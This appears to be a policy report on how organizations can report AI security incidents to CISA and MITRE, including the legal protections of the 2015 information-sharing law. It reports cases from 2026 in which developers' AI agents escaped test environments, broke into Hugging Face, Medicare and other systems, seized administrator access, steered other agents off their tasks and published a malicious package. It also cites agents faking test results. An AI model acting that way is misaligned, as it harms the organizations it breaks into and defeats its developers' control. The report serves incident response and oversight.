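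A complete description of a system can identify the organization that runs it, even if the report never names that organization. Suppose 400 hospitals use the same X-ray software. If a report gives the version, and one in ten hospitals runs it, 40 candidates remain. If the report adds that the hospital retrained the model on children's scans, and one in ten of those 40 did so, four remain. A competitor could then find the right one with a few phone calls, or with none if the report linked to a published model card.

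CISA or MITRE can reduce this risk by passing on only part of the description. But if the children's scans caused the failure, leaving out any mention of them would hide the cause from the other three hospitals with the same problem.

A short report is enough at first for many attacks. The reporter could describe what the attacker did, what the system could access and what others should check, then give further details if asked. The MathGPT case would fit in a sentence: an application ran code that a language model had written from users' questions, and that code could read the application's API key. A developer could act on this without knowing which application was involved.

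## Legal protection and government capacity behind the playbook

Before the hospital emails CISA about the stranger's job in its Ray queue, its lawyer will want to know who could use the email against the hospital. That depends mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects ordinary technical facts about an attack fairly generously but is less suited to AI failures. Congress has let the Act expire twice since September 2025.

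### What the 2015 Act offers

The 2015 Act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a vulnerability, such as the network address the stranger's job came from. A defensive measure is a way to detect, prevent or limit a threat, such as a firewall rule that blocks that address. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice explain the conditions for protection in DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024):

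- The hospital must share for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability.
- It must first remove any personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. Patients' names would nearly always have to go, but the sender's address on a phishing email could stay.
- It must protect the indicators against unauthorized access.
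- If it passes on something it received, it must respect any lawful restrictions the source placed on it.

The last condition probably gives the Traffic Light Protocol some legal effect. A bank that posts a TLP:AMBER warning on its public website could lose the 2015 Act's protection for that post, though it faces no penalty under the Act.

The same goes for the other conditions. A hospital that forgets to delete a patient's name from a report doesn't violate the 2015 Act, but it loses the Act's protection for that report and has to rely on whatever other laws apply.

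The best-known protection is against lawsuits. If somebody sues the hospital for sharing an indicator, the court must promptly dismiss the case. This protection covers only the sharing, so patients whose records leaked could still sue over the leak.

The hospital gets this protection only if it reports through a qualifying channel. According to DHS and DOJ, emails to CISA, its web form and its automated exchange all qualify, and the email needs no special wording. If the hospital emails the FBI first, it gets the 2015 Act's other protections but not the one against lawsuits. Once it has told CISA, it can discuss the same indicator with the FBI and stay protected. A company's report to its own federal regulator also qualifies. The two departments add that reporting a crime to the police rarely creates liability anyway, which makes the order less important, but emailing CISA first has no drawback.

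The protection against lawsuits also depends on who owns the hospital, because it covers only private organizations and those public bodies that provide utilities such as water or electricity. A county-run hospital can't use it, though it gets most of the other protections.

Information shared with the federal government under the 2015 Act is exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information requests. Sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, so the hospital can send CISA an indicator from a report prepared for its lawyers without giving an opponent in court a new argument for seeing the rest of the report.

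Regulators may not use a shared indicator in an enforcement action against the hospital. They may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules, and they can still act on anything the hospital has to disclose under another law.

The 2015 Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange indicators with competitors, as long as they don't use the exchange to discuss prices, customer lists or plans for competing. It also overrides conflicting federal and state laws, including state privacy laws.

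### Sharing with MITRE instead

The 2015 Act gives the hospital less protection if it reports to MITRE instead of CISA. DHS and DOJ count companies and other private organizations as private entities, so MITRE almost certainly qualifies as one even though the government provides nearly all its revenue. A report to MITRE must meet the same conditions as one to CISA, but several of the protections cover only information that a government receives.

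| Risk to the hospital | If it tells CISA | If it tells MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Protected, if the hospital is private and uses an approved route | Protected, if the hospital is private |
| A public-records request | Exempt | No exemption unless MITRE passes the information to a government |
| Loss of privilege or trade secrets | Protected | No equivalent protection |
| Enforcement by a regulator | Regulators may not use the indicator | No equivalent protection |
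| An antitrust claim | Protected when partners exchange indicators with one another | Protected |

Public-records laws matter little here because they generally don't cover a private organization's files. Losing privilege is a more serious concern. If the hospital sends MITRE an investigator's report that its lawyers commissioned, a patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital gave up the right to keep the report secret. The hospital should write a new technical description for MITRE instead.

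If MITRE later gives the hospital's indicator to CISA under the 2015 Act, the government protections apply to what CISA receives. If MITRE shares the indicator improperly, the hospital should still keep its own protection against lawsuits. DHS and DOJ explain that when an ISAC improperly passes on a member's information, only the ISAC loses that protection, and the same reasoning should apply to MITRE.

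The 2015 Act covers sharing with foreign companies but not with foreign governments. The hospital could therefore exchange indicators with Lloyds Banking Group or National Australia Bank, which both worked on MITRE's Secure AI project. To warn one of the British or Australian agencies that contributed to the playbook, it would do better to have CISA pass the warning on.

### Which AI reports qualify

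The hospital's near miss easily qualifies. DHS and DOJ's examples include a company reporting an address from which somebody seems to be testing for an unpatched flaw, and malware that never ran. Ray's missing permission check also qualifies. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. The software's maker doesn't have to agree, so the hospital could have reported the missing check while Anyscale was still calling it a design decision.

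An attacker's prompt usually qualifies as an indicator too, because indicators include methods of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability. The prompt that made MathGPT reveal its API key is a clear example.

It is more doubtful that the statute covers a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The U.S. Code defines security controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, but a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing poisons protects people outside the system. A cautious lawyer wouldn't want to rely on the argument that the prompt damaged the chatbot's integrity. The statute also excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms, which might include much of what ordinary users do to get around a chatbot's rules.

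Distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers, raises a similar problem. ATLAS lists the copying of Claude's abilities in this way as an incident. The copier may do nothing more than open accounts and ask many questions. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. This seems right, because a company deciding whether to warn its competitors shouldn't have to rely on a debatable reading of the law.

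The 2015 Act probably does not cover AI misbehavior that nobody provoked. Suppose the hospital's AI assistant mistakenly deletes patient files while doing a task the staff gave it. The damage is the same as if an intruder had deleted them, but a cybersecurity threat requires an unauthorized effort to do harm. DHS and DOJ exclude authorized activities that happen to have bad effects, such as heavy use of a network.

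Part of that report might still qualify for protection. If the assistant could delete files it never needed to touch, an intruder who took control of it could delete them too, so the hospital could describe the excessive permission as a vulnerability. The law would protect that description, but perhaps not an account of what the assistant did during the incident.

Information about a failed safeguard also has to be divided into two parts. How an attacker got past a filter counts as a method of defeating a security control if the filter protected the system and not just its users. But if the hospital had turned the filter off because it annoyed the doctors, that fact is probably not "necessary to describe or identify" the threat, as the definition requires. Other hospitals could learn a lot from that fact, but it is the one the hospital's lawyer will be most reluctant to share in writing.

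The 2015 Act does allow some context. DHS and DOJ accept a description of how a system normally runs if readers need it to understand the attack, an account of the damage, including repair costs, and in some cases the victim's identity. They warn against sending a whole hard drive or bulk network logs, because most of the contents won't be indicators. The same is true of an AI agent's logs, which is another reason for the hospital to pick out the few lines that show the attack.

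The two departments acknowledge that their guidance doesn't have the force of law, and a judge could read the statute differently.

### Two lapses and a deadline in December 2026

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress has since extended it three times, each time in a government funding bill.

| Date | What happened | Act extended to |
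|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires | – |
| 12 November 2025 | A funding law that ends the shutdown revives it | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs another funding law, after a second lapse of a few days | 30 September 2026 |
| 1 September 2026 | The House approves a stopgap bill that the Senate had passed on 8 August | 11 December 2026 |

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) gives the dates of the first extension, and Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) gives those of the second. The third took longer to settle because the House had first voted for a version ending on 4 December, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*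 (2026) reports that the later date was in force by early November.

The extensions did not change the definitions. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the February law changed only the expiry date. Brown describes that extension as retroactive to 30 September 2025, which would also cover reports that companies sent during the lapses. A company that shared sensitive information in October 2025 should still ask its lawyer whether the report is protected, because it sent the report after the 2015 Act had expired and before anyone knew whether Congress would revive it.

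On 4 December 2026, the 2015 Act was a week from expiring, and Congress had not agreed on what would follow. The annual defense bill was the best prospect for a long renewal. Section 1706 of the House's version would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and address its use for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that section in the final bill.

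The defense bill failed to advance in July, when a 50–46 Senate vote was not enough to begin debate. In December the parties were still arguing about whether it should cut off money for the war with Iran. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a large package that would fund the government and perhaps include the defense bill. Thune said negotiations were continuing and that the text would have to come out that weekend to meet the deadline. If the package failed, Congress could still pass a fourth short extension.

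The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the 2015 Act. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if Congress added an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the Act with CISA, the agency with the same initials, whose past work on online content had angered Paul. The amendment has little to do with whether a hospital can share an attacker's network address without legal risk.

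The lapses did not clearly do much damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged organizations that might have started sharing or shared more.

Daniel's suspicion matters more for AI. Security companies that have exchanged indicators for years already have contracts, routines and legal approval for it, but the hospital has none of these. Its lawyer would have to approve a first report under a law that might expire within weeks, and the easiest advice would be to wait. MITRE and CISA both need first reports from organizations like this one, so repeated short extensions may hurt them in a way that existing sharing groups wouldn't notice. Other programs also depend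 on the 2015 Act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups warning that a lapse would undermine Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supports a long renewal but doesn't think legal protection is the best incentive. In FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025), he argued that companies will share more if they see the government act on what they send. Legal protection can only remove a reason not to report. CISA now has far fewer staff to act on reports, or even to answer them.

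### CISA since January 2025

CISA has lost about a third of its staff since it published the playbook in January 2025, and JCDC also lost contractors that July.

Critics and the agency describe the results differently. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had sent fewer alerts in the year since the 2015 Act first expired, and he blamed lower "staffing and dollars" across federal cybersecurity. He also pointed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now adds explanatory details to only some of the vulnerabilities it catalogs. Daniel's members regularly use this kind of information, so he is well placed to notice a decline, but he gave no figures.

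Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told a conference on 30 October 2025 that "CISA is operational" and described a "fairly high pace of activity". According to FedTech, he mentioned emergency directives to federal agencies, joint advisories with allied governments, and JCDC. He spoke during the shutdown, when the 2015 Act had lapsed, so his point that work had continued was fair.

Both accounts could be true. Andersen's examples are mostly things CISA publishes or orders, and a smaller agency can keep these up by assigning its remaining staff to them. The playbook also needs analysts to work through each email from a hospital. If CISA has too few analysts for this, the hospital won't hear back, but outsiders won't see a gap in the agency's publications.

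The state of JCDC.AI is even harder to judge. It doesn't appear to have announced any exercises since the two in 2024. The trust that companies built with officials over the years also weakens when those officials leave and nobody introduces their successors.

CISA's partners also lost a forum when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. The council had let companies and officials discuss threats without following the rules that open many federal advisory meetings to the public. The government did not replace it until July 2026, with a new body called ANCHOR-CI.

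The 2015 Act did not fill that sixteen-month gap. It protects shared indicators, but a bank, a power company and an official having a useful conversation will soon discuss other things, such as which suppliers worry them and what the government should do. JCDC was separate from the council, so companies could still email it or take its calls, but their lawyers may well have been warier of group discussions during that time. ANCHOR-CI should help if its members believe that what they say there will stay private, but it is too early to tell whether they do.

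### Signs of use, and the alert of November 2026

There is very little public evidence that anyone has used the playbook. CISA doesn't appear to have published a count of reports, a case in which a report led to a warning, or an anonymized example from a real partner. It promised to update the playbook over time, but it doesn't seem to have released a revised edition since the original in January 2025. An update would have been worthwhile because companies have since given AI agents far more access to their systems, and the checklist covers agents only briefly.

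Partners may still be sending reports. Confidential reports leave few public traces when the system works well, and a company whose report prevented an attack has no reason to announce it. But CISA could publish the number of reports it receives without exposing anyone.

CISA still publishes advice on AI. With partners, it has advised organizations adopting AI agents to limit what the agents can reach, especially sensitive data and critical systems. Its alert of 30 November 2026 is more revealing because it draws on attacks CISA handled itself. The alert concerns agentic offensive frameworks, tools that use language models to automate stages of a hacking operation. CISA named five, including ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike.

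Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes CISA as saying it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of incidents, and MeriTalk notes that CISA didn't name the federal agencies.

According to CISA, these tools let attackers use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. A hospital can therefore respond with measures it already understands. CISA recommends taking systems off the public internet where possible, fixing the riskiest flaws first, using logins that resist phishing, and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely. It also advises deciding in advance who may shut a system down. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in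 seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour.

The FBI had warned about ARTEX on 13 November, before the alert, and Help Net Security reports that other national agencies had already given most of the same advice during the previous month. But CISA could add that the attacks had reached American government networks, which an American hospital could not have learned from other countries' general advice.

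The alert doesn't prove that the playbook works, because CISA didn't say how it learned of the incidents. CISA defends federal networks, so it could have found many of them without a report from any company. Most of them probably fall outside the playbook, since the playbook's definition depends on the target. The 2015 Act is broader in this respect, protecting a company that reports the attacker's address whether the target was a language model or a payroll database.

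The alert would have been more useful with a count of incidents. "Numerous" could mean twelve or twelve hundred, and a hospital choosing between new logins and a new scanner might decide differently if it knew the number. CISA could have given the total, the period it covered, and how many of the intruders got past the first machine without identifying any victim. It could also have said how many of the incidents it first heard about from a company.

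## The AI agent breaches of 2026 as a test of both channels

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computers. In each of the three cases below, a developer was running the agents without its full set of usual safeguards. The agents entered real systems while trying to complete a task, though nobody had told them to attack those organizations. CISA and MITRE presumably designed their channels with human attackers in mind, so these cases are a useful test of how each channel would handle an intrusion that no person intended.

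### Who noticed, and whom they told

| | Hugging Face | Three organizations | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agents | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Break-in | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| Victim finds out | By 16 July, by itself | 27 July, from Anthropic (one not yet reached by 30 July) | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Developer finds out | 20 July | 24 July | 11 August |
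| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public finds out | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company knew by 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible.

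OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research network, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

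OpenAI then asked two outside groups to study the agents' behavior: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account for what its staff knew before and after that week.

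Anthropic reviewed its own tests because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found all three cases among 141,006 test runs. The agents had been working in environments from Irregular, an evaluation company, and neither company realized they were connected to the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it reached had noticed nothing, so they might never have found out without the review.

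The Medicare case took much longer. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and Services Australia runs the portal, which gives researchers health statistics. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of the break-in to 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

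The announcement came 98 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia, and the news then took 14 days to move through the Australian government. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed its 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". It had told Hugging Face within a day, but in that case the victim was already investigating and could help confirm the connection.

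OpenAI had an incident to report, but its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to a mailbox meant for vulnerabilities. Services Australia therefore treated it as a vulnerability report and spent the first few days checking whether the flaw was real.

### The victims' reports

For the victims, all three cases are ordinary cyber incidents in which an intruder got in without permission. An American victim could report this through CISA's general web form without deciding whether AI was involved. Services Australia had an equivalent channel in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, which it notified on 15 September.

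The playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is harder to apply because the target has to be an AI system or depend on one. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to meeting that requirement. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and read part of a dataset for evaluating models. A sensible analyst would accept a report of this breach because the company's business is AI models and their data, even though a machine that processes datasets isn't necessarily an AI system and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

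The other victims probably fall outside the definition. The Medicare portal was an old website. Anthropic's agents got into a database, a security company's systems and an internet-facing application, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that any of these systems relied on AI.

This gap does limited harm because a victim can get help without the AI label. The AI checklist also wouldn't add much for these victims, since its questions about models and agents are mostly about the victim's own. A company attacked by someone else's agent would have to mention the agent under attribution, where CISA asks about the attacker's tools.

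### The developers' reports

OpenAI could have reported the Hugging Face case under the AI definition because its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. They took over parts of the research network where OpenAI tests its models, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster of its machines. OpenAI had given them permission to attack practice targets, but not this network. OpenAI was therefore a victim too, and CISA could have treated its research network as an AI system endangered without authority.

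This reasoning does not hold for the Medicare portal or Anthropic's three cases. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems, and it reports no damage there. Nobody stole the models, altered them or made them unavailable. The models were the source of the intrusions, but the playbook's definition depends only on the target.

CISA left AI safety out of the playbook, which weighs against arguing that an agent's integrity has failed when it uses means its developer would forbid. That definition would also turn many of a chatbot's bad answers into cybersecurity incidents.

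The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents suits these cases better because its test is whether an AI system caused the harm. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies the break-ins as an AI incident because malfunctioning AI systems directly caused the unauthorized access. The entry is AI-generated and isn't an official OECD view. Still, a developer that read it would know its case belonged in the monitor, whereas it couldn't tell from CISA's definition whether the case qualified.

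A developer could still email JCDC about any of these cases, because CISA also wants reports of ordinary malicious activity. But the developer's lawyers would have more to worry about than the hospital's, which would only be reporting a stranger's break-in. OpenAI would have to admit to a break-in of its own, and JCDC includes the FBI and the Department of Justice. The worry is realistic, since Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare break-in was a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic still published their July cases within a week of discovering them, so legal risk doesn't always keep developers quiet.

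### Attack for one side, accident for the other

MITRE's invitation to report "attacks or accidents" covers all three cases, whichever side reports them. Hugging Face suffered an attack. For OpenAI, which calls its models' actions unintended, the same incident was an accident. Anthropic's cases are even more clearly accidents, because Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Services Australia could also have submitted a report.

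The same event could therefore reach MITRE twice under different descriptions. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both filled in the form on 19 July, MITRE would have had one report about an unknown attacker and another about misbehaving test agents. Its analysts could have connected the two reports through the stolen credentials, but only if they compared them before removing identifying details. Otherwise, members would have read about two separate incidents.

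The victim's report would also fit MITRE's attack-based format better than the developer's, because OpenAI's most useful lessons concern how it trained and tested its models. OpenAI blames the breach on impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from some agents that drew others away from their assigned goals. Another developer could check its own tests for all three, but ATLAS has no category for an impossible task.

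Anthropic could have used the exchange to send a simpler warning that other developers using Irregular's environments might have had the same unnoticed internet connection. Those developers would have wanted to know before their next test. Anthropic did publicly urge other developers to run similar reviews, but a confidential report could have reached them sooner, because Anthropic could have sent it on 24 July without first working out what to tell the public.

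### When the agent fails

Suppose somebody asks the hospital's appointment assistant to find a free X-ray slot. The calendar won't load, so the assistant tries to log in to the payroll server, which also holds the staff schedule. The server rejects the attempts, and an administrator sees them the next morning.

CISA invites reports of attempted intrusions and suspicious activity, so the hospital could report this if it thought somebody had manipulated the assistant, perhaps with instructions hidden in a patient's email. If it found that the assistant had acted unprompted, it would probably conclude that CISA wasn't interested, because there would be no attacker to report and the payroll server isn't an AI system. MITRE would probably take the report, since it accepts red-teaming exercises in which nobody is harmed. But it would be odd to call a blocked login attempt an accident, and MITRE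 hasn't specifically asked for near misses.

OpenAI had a real near miss like this on 8 May, when an agent that couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to reach the internet and failed. Its technical report shows how the problem grew:

- **26 May.** By this date other agents have reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team notices some of this activity.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test can continue.
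- **5 July.** After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken control of a server that supplies them with software. They take it offline and tell JFrog, the maker of the server's software, about the flaw the next day.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. Agents are on the internet again by the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

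Anthropic found its own cases within three days of OpenAI's announcement in July, which is the best evidence here that telling other developers about an incident helps them find their own. A warning to other developers in late May might have helped Anthropic find the open internet connection sooner and prevent any break-ins that came later.

But an outside channel like CISA's or MITRE's probably wouldn't have received one. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't yet understand that agents were leaving one another messages, or why this mattered.

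The volume of reports is another difficulty. OpenAI's later review covered billions of training and test runs. If even one in a million contained a blocked attempt, there would be thousands of reports, more than CISA's reduced staff could read. CISA would have to limit its invitation, for example to attempts that nearly worked or revealed an unknown flaw.

### Signs that anyone used JCDC or MITRE

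There is no clear public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face used JCDC or MITRE's exchange to warn others. Hugging Face and Anthropic mention neither channel in their disclosures. This is weak evidence that the companies didn't use them, because confidential use might not be visible and OpenAI already knew JCDC from the exercise in Reston.

Parts of the US government knew about the Hugging Face case. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI had been notified before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was briefed. Neither article reports whether CISA passed anything on to its partners.

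The warnings we can see went either to the affected organizations or to the public. OpenAI contacted the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used. One of Anthropic's models had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software. The package ran on 15 machines, so Anthropic gave PyPI's team the details they needed to look for traces. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which had worked on MITRE's Secure AI project, published emergency guidance on 28 July. OT-ISAC, a sharing center for organizations that run industrial equipment, also covered the case in *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident*.

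Public accounts also contained practical advice. Hugging Face reported that commercial AI models had refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company used a model on its own machines instead, and advised other companies to have one ready. A hospital's security team could follow that advice without joining an information-sharing program.

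JCDC could still have helped by connecting the two investigations. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. If Hugging Face had sent these details to JCDC by 16 July, and JCDC had circulated them to its AI companies, OpenAI could have recognized its own server up to four days earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the breach of Hugging Face, but the agents were still gaining access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

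JCDC would probably have helped most with the Medicare portal. Australian agencies had contributed to the playbook, so CISA presumably knew whom to call in Canberra. A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate on 11 August could have replaced the email sent to a public mailbox a month later. OpenAI has since become faster on its own. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that live monitoring had allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours.

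### The case for a narrow security channel

CISA could reply that its definition is fine and that unintended agent behavior needs a different process. This argument is strong because a security analyst can trace an address and warn other victims without access to the model, but finding out why a model behaved as it did requires that access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, neither of which a company would email to CISA.

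METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. CISA can't do anything about an agent that fakes its test results, though this may seriously worry the agent's developer. If JCDC received many such reports, it would take longer to get to reports of break-ins.

But nobody can sort the cases reliably at the start. On 16 July Hugging Face couldn't tell whether it was dealing with criminals or somebody's experiment. Even afterwards, the developers classify their cases differently. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI called its breach a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developer intends) as much as of security. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure. With two separate processes, a developer could also choose whichever seemed less likely to cause it trouble.

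It therefore makes sense to keep the investigations separate but start them from a single report. Whenever an agent enters an outside system, the developer should tell a security body at once, because the victim has to close the security gap whether or not anyone intended an attack. Researchers can study the model's behavior later.

Australia may combine the two. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that developers there can currently choose whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report them. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare case. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), covers both "misaligned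 behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents", with a time limit for reporting.

That recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, though Infobae describes the decision as already made. Infobae also notes that the government's statement sets no deadlines or penalties and doesn't define when a model is out of control. Lawmakers will have to decide whether to count blocked attempts, such as the hospital assistant's failed login to the payroll server.

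## Exchanges proposed or built since

Australia is considering a duty to report, while American bodies have mostly responded with more voluntary channels. Since July 2025, the government, companies and researchers have proposed or launched five channels that overlap with the playbook or with MITRE's exchange.

| Arrangement | What people share | Who shares it | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
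| AI-ISAC | Threats to the security of AI | AI companies and the government | Under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities found with AI | Companies, researchers and agencies | Taking reports since July 2026 |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Uninstructed actions by agents in training or evaluation | AI developers | Published in October 2026 |
| SAFE | AI security incidents and near misses | Companies that make or use AI | A draft in August 2026 |
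| FLARE-AI | Flaws and incidents in general-purpose AI | Anyone | A working demo in July 2026 |

### An ISAC for AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. Its purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, would be to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC to serve a technology rather than an industry, which is sensible because a bank, a power company and a hospital may all be running the same poisoned model.

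Through an AI-ISAC, AI companies would tell one another about threats and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators. Neither older arrangement fully provides this, since MITRE's Secure AI project lacked the big AI developers and CISA's playbook gives them only a contact address at the agency. If attackers found a new way to steal API keys from one developer's customers, the AI-ISAC's analysts could ask the other developers that same day whether they had seen it.

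The center would deal with security threats, so, like CISA, it would probably have little use for a report of a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose. It would also depend on the 2015 Act. The security policy think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the administration's approach to AI risks relies heavily on the voluntary collaboration this law makes possible.

On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that the plan was a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Officials don't appear to have announced anything since.

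The worry about duplication is fair. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, answered the Action Plan with a post titled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. An existing center has members, contracts and lawyers who have approved the sharing, so it could start an AI group much sooner than the government could create a new body. But AI developers might get less say in a center built for a broader industry.

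### What Gold Eagle is for

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with the help of AI. New models can search code for flaws so quickly that the volunteers who maintain open-source software can't keep up with the reports. President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and others. The White House announced the launch on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

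The name "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" is misleading for anyone looking for a place to report an AI incident. The order refers only to scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirming them, and getting patches written and distributed, and the software need not contain any AI. A law firm's alert on Mondaq therefore advises companies to report active incidents through existing channels. If the hospital used an AI tool to find Ray's missing permission check, it could report the missing check to Gold Eagle, but it would have to report the stranger's job to CISA or MITRE.

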